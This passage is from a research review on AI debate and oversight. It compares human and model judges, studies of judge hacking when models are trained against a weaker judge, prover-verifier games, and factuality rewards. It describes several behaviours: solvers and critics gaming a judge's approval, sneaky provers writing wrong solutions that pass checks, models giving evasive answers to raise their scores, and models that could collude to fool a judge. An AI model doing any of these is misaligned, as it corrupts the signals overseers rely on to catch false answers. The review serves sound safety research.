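Perhaps the most important limitation is that the researchers wrote the statements themselves from published sources, and no experts verified them. For example, they counted as true the statement that 3D printing has made it possible to manufacture human organs. Whether a specialist would agree depends heavily on what counts as an organ. If some of the official answers are wrong, the researchers would have marked judges wrong when debate led them to the truth.

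### Does debate supply what the judge lacks?

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change an existing belief. Elasky and colleagues' results add the condition that the judge has to check what the critic provides. Together these suggest that debate helps when it supplies something the judge lacks and can check, which would explain the whole set of experiments. The results for human judges are a first test of this explanation.

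| Experiment | What the judge could check | Before | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations from a hidden story | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Verified quotations from a hidden story | About 50% | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Verified quotations, but fewer of them | About 50% | 78% | 80% |
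| Rahman and colleagues | No sources, only the arguments | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues, main group | No sources, only the arguments | 41% | 58% | 49% |

("Before" refers to the debate groups in the last two rows. The consultancy groups started at 61% and 51%.)

Judges improved on their starting accuracy by about 28 points or more when they could rely on verified quotations, and by 7 to 16 points when they had only the arguments. This fits the explanation if judges can check claims to varying degrees. Rahman's and Carro's judges could not open a source, but they could notice when one side left a point unanswered or when a claim conflicted with something they knew. For instance, someone who vaguely remembers Concorde can partly check a debater's claim that supersonic passenger flights once existed.

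But the experiments differ in too many other ways for the pattern to be conclusive. The story questions had answers in a short text that both debaters had read, whereas the evidence on COVID-19 is vast and partly contradictory. Khan's judges also had weeks of practice. And the explanation can be stretched to fit GPT-4's failure to beat consultancy, by saying that GPT-4 didn't supply enough, but nobody predicted that beforehand.

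The model judges' results are harder to explain. Gemma's collapse makes sense if it was too weak to evaluate the arguments. Strong judges that already knew most of the answers had little to gain, which would explain why most of them changed only slightly. But that doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 improved by nearly six points while Claude Sonnet 4, which started at almost the same level, got worse.

Alternatively, the result may depend on the gap in ability between judge and debaters. Carro and colleagues see such a pattern in Kenton and colleagues' study, where debate could reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. This explanation fits the results for model judges fairly well but those for human judges badly, since the gap between people and Claude Opus 4.5 is presumably the widest. Carro and colleagues call their interpretation tentative because they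 didn't vary the gap directly.

Judges may also have reached the truth in some of these experiments because current models argue poorly for falsehoods. Developers train them to be honest, and Khan and colleagues are unsure whether debate would work with models inclined to deceive. Michael and colleagues got good results with human debaters, who did not have this limitation. This is some reassurance, but only for debates about short stories with verified quotations.

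### An experiment on expert-level questions

To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to vary separately whether the judge lacks knowledge of the facts or skill in applying them, and whether the judge can check the sources. They could start with legal and medical questions whose answers several experts have confirmed, and pair each right answer with a wrong one. Half of the wrong answers would contain a false or outdated fact, such as the six-year time limit. The other half would state every fact correctly but apply it wrongly, such as by applying a tenants' law to a lodger. Some judges would be allowed to open every source the debaters quoted, while others would see only the arguments.

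Within each of these four combinations, the researchers would randomly assign judges to one of three groups:

- Open consultancy with a single model
- Debate, in which a second model replies
- The quotations that both debaters chose, without their arguments

If debate works by showing judges text they haven't seen, judges who see only the quotations should do about as well as those who read the debate, and neither group should gain much when an answer's facts are right but its reasoning is wrong. If debate works by exposing bad reasoning, judges who read it should do better than those who see only the quotations, especially on answers that misapply a true rule. If judges need to check the debaters' claims, debate should help much more when they can open the sources.

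The debaters would have to be about equally skilled at defending true and false answers, or judges might choose the true answer for the wrong reason. The researchers could test this beforehand by showing other judges one side at a time. They should also report how often the model's own answer is right, because even if debate beats open consultancy, it may be less accurate than accepting that answer.

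The experiment would be large but affordable. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80%, researchers need about 290 independent judgements per group. To show that debate helps by ten points more in one condition than in another, they need about 580 per group, or roughly 7,000 across 12 groups. At 11 minutes each, as in Rahman and colleagues' study, these would take just under 1,300 hours, not much more than the thousand or so hours that Khan and colleagues' judges spent. Experts' time for writing and confirming the questions would probably cost more than the judges' time.

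## Do these checks hold when a model is trained to pass them?

A judge that catches most of the errors in today's answers may catch far fewer once its verdicts become a reward. Training favours whatever the judge approves, including false answers that it approves by mistake. Suppose a judge catches 95% of false answers about deposit claims, and a model that doesn't know the time limit tries 64 different false answers. If each has a separate 5% chance of getting past the judge, the chance that at least one succeeds is

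> 1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 0.96

When a model is trained to pass a judge's checks, false answers that the judge accepts become more common. The judge is as good as before, but training has selected the false answers it now sees for passing its checks.

In judge hacking, a model learns during training to win the judge's approval without being right. This is a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting errors in any reward. Wen and colleagues observed something similar with human evaluators, who approved more of the wrong answers after the model was trained than before. Most of the newer experiments use a model as the judge.

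### Training against a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic can protect the judge from reward hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a model's verdicts replace human ratings. The task was competition mathematics. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, except in one comparison run.

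A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to solve the problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout, judged whether its final answers were right. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The larger model started slightly below that level but soon overtook it. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. In the debate version, it also read a critique written by a second copy of the larger model. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

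To measure judge hacking, the researchers tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

> MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers that the judge approves and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers that it approves and rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge approves 74 of those and 23 of the 25 wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct 76% of the time, but its MCC is only 0.17, because it approves wrong answers almost as often as right ones.

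In the baseline, the judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell, and the MCC declined steadily. With a critic, the MCC took much longer to decline, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on correct answers. The gain at the peak is only two points, but this comparison favors the baseline, because the researchers needed the correct answers to find its peak. A developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training and could easily go past the peak. Kenton and colleagues consider debate's steadier accuracy more important than its higher peak, which seems right.

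The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. They also had only three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with correct answers. The debate runs learned more slowly because the researchers cut each training step to a quarter of its size and spent half of the training on the critic. Slower learning alone could delay judge hacking, and training a baseline at the same pace would show by how much.

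Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge picked the better of two solutions, much as people do when RLHF collects their preferences, the solver learned to hack the judge faster than in the baseline. Requiring the solver to show its work in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made its accuracy decline faster.

When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one problem to the next, whereas each problem may need different mathematics, which could explain why hacking spreads so easily. If that is also true of factual answers, a model could learn from legal questions what an evaluator overlooks and exploit it on medical ones.

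### Weaker judges and extra rounds

Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight becomes less successful as the capability gap between supervisor and model grows. Kenton and colleagues widened the gap by preventing the judge from reasoning before it answered and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The solver then learned to exploit the judge sooner. Adding a critique helped, and letting the solver reply to the critique helped more. With the reply, the solver trained with the weakened judge became almost as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and a critique alone. In preliminary runs, adding the reply gave no advantage with the normal judge.

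The researchers also instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but training overrode the instruction and accuracy reached a similar peak. The researchers acknowledge that this is a mild test, because an instruction is probably easier to override than a tendency to deceive learned in training.

### When the critic hacks the judge

The critic gets a higher reward when the judge rejects a solution, whether or not the solution is right. In preliminary runs without a length limit on critiques, the critic soon won on almost every problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team's post about the study, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented the collapse. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the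 players in some way like this. However, a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

Even with the limits, the critic learned to object to nearly everything, although its usual instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that this may not matter, because a developer would discard the critic after training and keep only the solver. The critic can therefore act like a defence lawyer, who argues the case regardless of guilt. This works if the judge can usually tell good objections from bad ones. A non-expert may not recognise that an objection is wrong when it calls a correct drug dose dangerous, and might teach the model to avoid giving doses.

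Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with false criticisms, so the judge's verdicts became less reliable. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the starting model had already mastered most of the easier problems used in that experiment, which led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

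A solver can improve while its judge gets worse. Suppose a critic lowers the judge's approval rate from 90% to 40% for right solutions and from 40% to 10% for wrong ones. The judge now rejects most right solutions, but a right solution still earns four times as much reward as a wrong one, so training still favors right solutions. A judge could therefore be useful in training but unreliable for checking whether a particular answer is true.

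Results conflict on whether the critic needs training. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, critics that did not learn alongside the solver did no better than the baseline. But they also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who found that adding a critic improved accuracy while optimising it added little. Gould and colleagues selected the best of several existing outputs instead of training the model, which probably puts less pressure on the judge.

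In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic using the correct answers. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or its verdicts too hard to change.

### Training debaters on hidden stories

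An earlier experiment came closer to factual questions. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on the QuALITY story questions, with the story hidden from the judge. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, originally agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, so they first trained it on human verdicts from Michael's and Khan's experiments. They then trained one set of models to win debates and another to persuade the judge as consultants.

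The debaters and the consultants both became more persuasive. The debaters' win rate against other versions rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became about four percentage points more accurate. The consultants convinced the judge 50% of the time, up from 36%, with no clear change in the judge's accuracy.

After training, debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story, while consultants seemed to quote less. The researchers also had GPT-4o, which was not used in training, judge the arguments. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. Consultants had apparently learned what convinced one particular judge. A second judge that the model has never trained against could therefore give a developer some warning of judge hacking, even without an answer key, but it wouldn't reveal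 weaknesses that both judges share.

Rebuttal contributed little to debate's advantage in this experiment. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates, averaged over training, and 75% of the time after reading side-by-side arguments from two consultants who had not seen each other's. One-round debates, which allowed no replies, worked as well as two-round debates. The judge seems to have gained mainly from seeing the evidence for both answers. Because the experiment assigned each debater a side, it can't show whether debate training would make a model's own answers more accurate.

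### Training answers to be easy to check

Instead of helping the judge, a developer can train the model to write answers that a weaker judge can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with primary-school mathematics problems. A large model from the GPT-4 family, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether they were right. Training alternated between the two:

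1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from all the earlier rounds.
2. The prover learned two roles. In the helpful role it earned the most for right solutions that the verifier accepted, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted.

The verifier trained on the sneaky solutions from the previous round, so a trick that the prover had already found was less likely to work again.

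OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors checking a model's work after it was trained only to get the right answer. With the prover-verifier method, people's accuracy and speed on the helpful solutions improved from round to round and ended about where they had been before training, while more of the solutions were correct. People also became worse at spotting the errors in sneaky solutions, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this finding came from a pilot study with possible design flaws.

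The helpful prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for training on correctness alone. They tried to avoid this loss by training one model to solve the problem and another, a translator, to rewrite the solution in an easily checked form without changing the answer. Their solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their own version of the original method. They did not test the translations on people, and they note that the original method may have done badly partly because its prover could not reason before writing.

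The relative size of the prover and verifier also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had about a sixtieth to a thousandth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to check. A verifier as large as the prover didn't work well either, possibly because the prover could predict the verifier's mistakes. The researchers had not tuned these extreme cases carefully, so better settings might have helped.

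The method would be hard to apply to legal advice for two reasons. First, training needs the right answer to every question, and Kirchner and colleagues expect the method to be less relevant where such answers are too hard or expensive to collect. Second, a mathematics solution contains everything a reader needs to check it, whereas the deposit answer could be clear and still leave the reader unable to tell whether the time limit is two years or six.

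### Short answers, long answers and factuality rewards

Automated fact-checkers directly provide rewards for factual questions, but a model can raise its score without becoming more useful. If the reward is the share of claims that are supported, a reply that says only "Deposit claims have a time limit" scores higher than the deposit answer, which has four supported claims out of six. Chen and colleagues' ratio, F/(T + 1), divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one, which gives the short reply 0.50 and the deposit answer 0.57. But a reply with five true claims that are just as uninformative scores 5/6, or 0.83.

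*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common failure in its experiments, in which models learned to avoid errors by giving very brief or uninformative answers. There was a clear trade-off between the number of claims and their accuracy, and one of the rewards meant to prevent evasive answers produced the lowest accuracy on three test sets.

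Chen and colleagues measured the effects of different weights by comparing each trained model's answers with the original model's. A win rate below 50% means the original's answers were better overall.

| What the reward covered | Rise in precision | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 24.7 points | 43.5% |
| Supported claims and relevance | 23.1 points | 54.4% |
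| The same, with a high weight on detail | 22 points | 45.7% |

The first model gave worse answers, partly because some of its facts had little to do with the question. A developer who looked only at precision would still have chosen it, because it made the largest gain in precision. The third model produced 88% more factual claims than the original, and irrelevant material seems to have become a problem again.

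Rewards based on experts' rubrics tend to cause the opposite problem. A rubric mostly gives points for what an answer includes, so a model can gain by including more. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Eat Your Precision* that training on such rewards made answers more complete but also longer, with more unnecessary or false content. On HealthBench, the trained model's answers won only 22.1% of comparisons with the original model's. When the researchers added a reward that required each part of an answer to be both necessary and factually correct, the win rate rose to 74.1%, with similar coverage of the rubric.

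These gains may also be hard to reproduce. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) used a smaller budget to rerun FactGRPO, a training method whose reward uses the same ratio as Chen and colleagues'. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on a second test set, roughly a tenth of the published gains, and the answers became less detailed. On a test of short factual questions, however, the trained model's answers were almost five times as long as the original model's. The smaller budget may explain the weak gains, but it's not encouraging that the reward changed the length of answers more clearly than their accuracy.

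### Juries and shared mistakes

A judge with scattered errors is harder to exploit than one that always makes the same mistake. Carro and colleagues report that work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) shows theoretically that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that a varied jury could reduce the risk.

A jury of judges can slow judge hacking, but training gives a model many attempts. Suppose three judges each miss 5% of false answers, and an answer needs approval from at least two of them. If their mistakes are independent, each false answer has a 0.7% chance of passing, and the chance that any of the 64 false answers passes falls from 96% with a single judge to 37%. If all three judges miss the same answers, it stays at 96%. Even with independent judges, a model that tries 1,000 false answers will almost certainly find one that passes.

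The votes that Carro and colleagues collected from model judges give only modest support to the idea of using a varied jury. The judges' discussions also raise a concern about juries made up of copies of one model. In these juries, a minority judge with the right answer abandoned it more often than one with a wrong answer switched to the right one, even when the first was more confident. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, which supports using a mix. But nobody had trained the debaters to persuade these panels, so the results don't show how long a varied jury would resist debaters who had been.

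### What a safety argument has to assume

Buhl and colleagues (2025) sketched a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Any argument of this kind depends on four assumptions: that training has made the model good at debating, that a good debater wins by being honest, that the model stays honest once people are using it, and that occasional errors are acceptable in that use.

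Kenton and colleagues' critic got better at winning by making poor objections, which is a problem for the second assumption. Their solver is more reassuring, but they measured only whether its final answers were correct, and a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. Two models that already had harmful aims could cooperate to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect debate training to avoid this by starting with models that are not yet inclined to cooperate in this way, but a safety case would have to defend that assumption too.

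### What a test on factual questions would need

The results on judge hacking from Kenton, Wells, Kirchner, and Kim and Lee all come from mathematics, where a program can compare a final answer with the key. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou also used tasks with verifiable answers to test prover-estimator debate with trained models. Arnesen and colleagues' questions were about stories and had known answers. The experiments with factuality rewards do concern claims about the world, but they mostly measured success with automated checkers and model judges, which may have the same weaknesses as the reward.

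Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect in subjects where answers are less clear-cut than in mathematics. They say the most critical open question is whether debate's benefits carry over.

A comparable factual experiment would train models on legal and medical questions using only a weaker judge's verdicts. The training questions wouldn't need known answers, which would keep the cost down. Experts would have to agree on answers to a separate set of questions, and the developer would have to avoid using those answers in training or in deciding when to stop it. The experiment would compare a model trained by a judge working alone, one trained by a judge with a critic, and one trained by a judge that can also open the sources, with all three models learning at the same pace.

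Experts would grade answers from several stages of training without knowing which stage or version of the model produced them. Non-experts would judge the same answers, to show whether people become easier to mislead along with the model judge. The study would need about 330 graded answers at each of the two stages compared to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 75% to 65%. It would need about 7,000 per version to detect a difference as small as the one between Kenton and colleagues' two peaks. An affordable study should therefore look for a large fall in accuracy late in training rather than a slightly higher peak.

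The experts should record omissions and the number of useful claims as well as errors. Otherwise, a model that learned to say very little would appear to have improved. Some questions should also have an outdated answer that is common on the web, like the six-year limit, because the judge and the critic might both treat it as correct.
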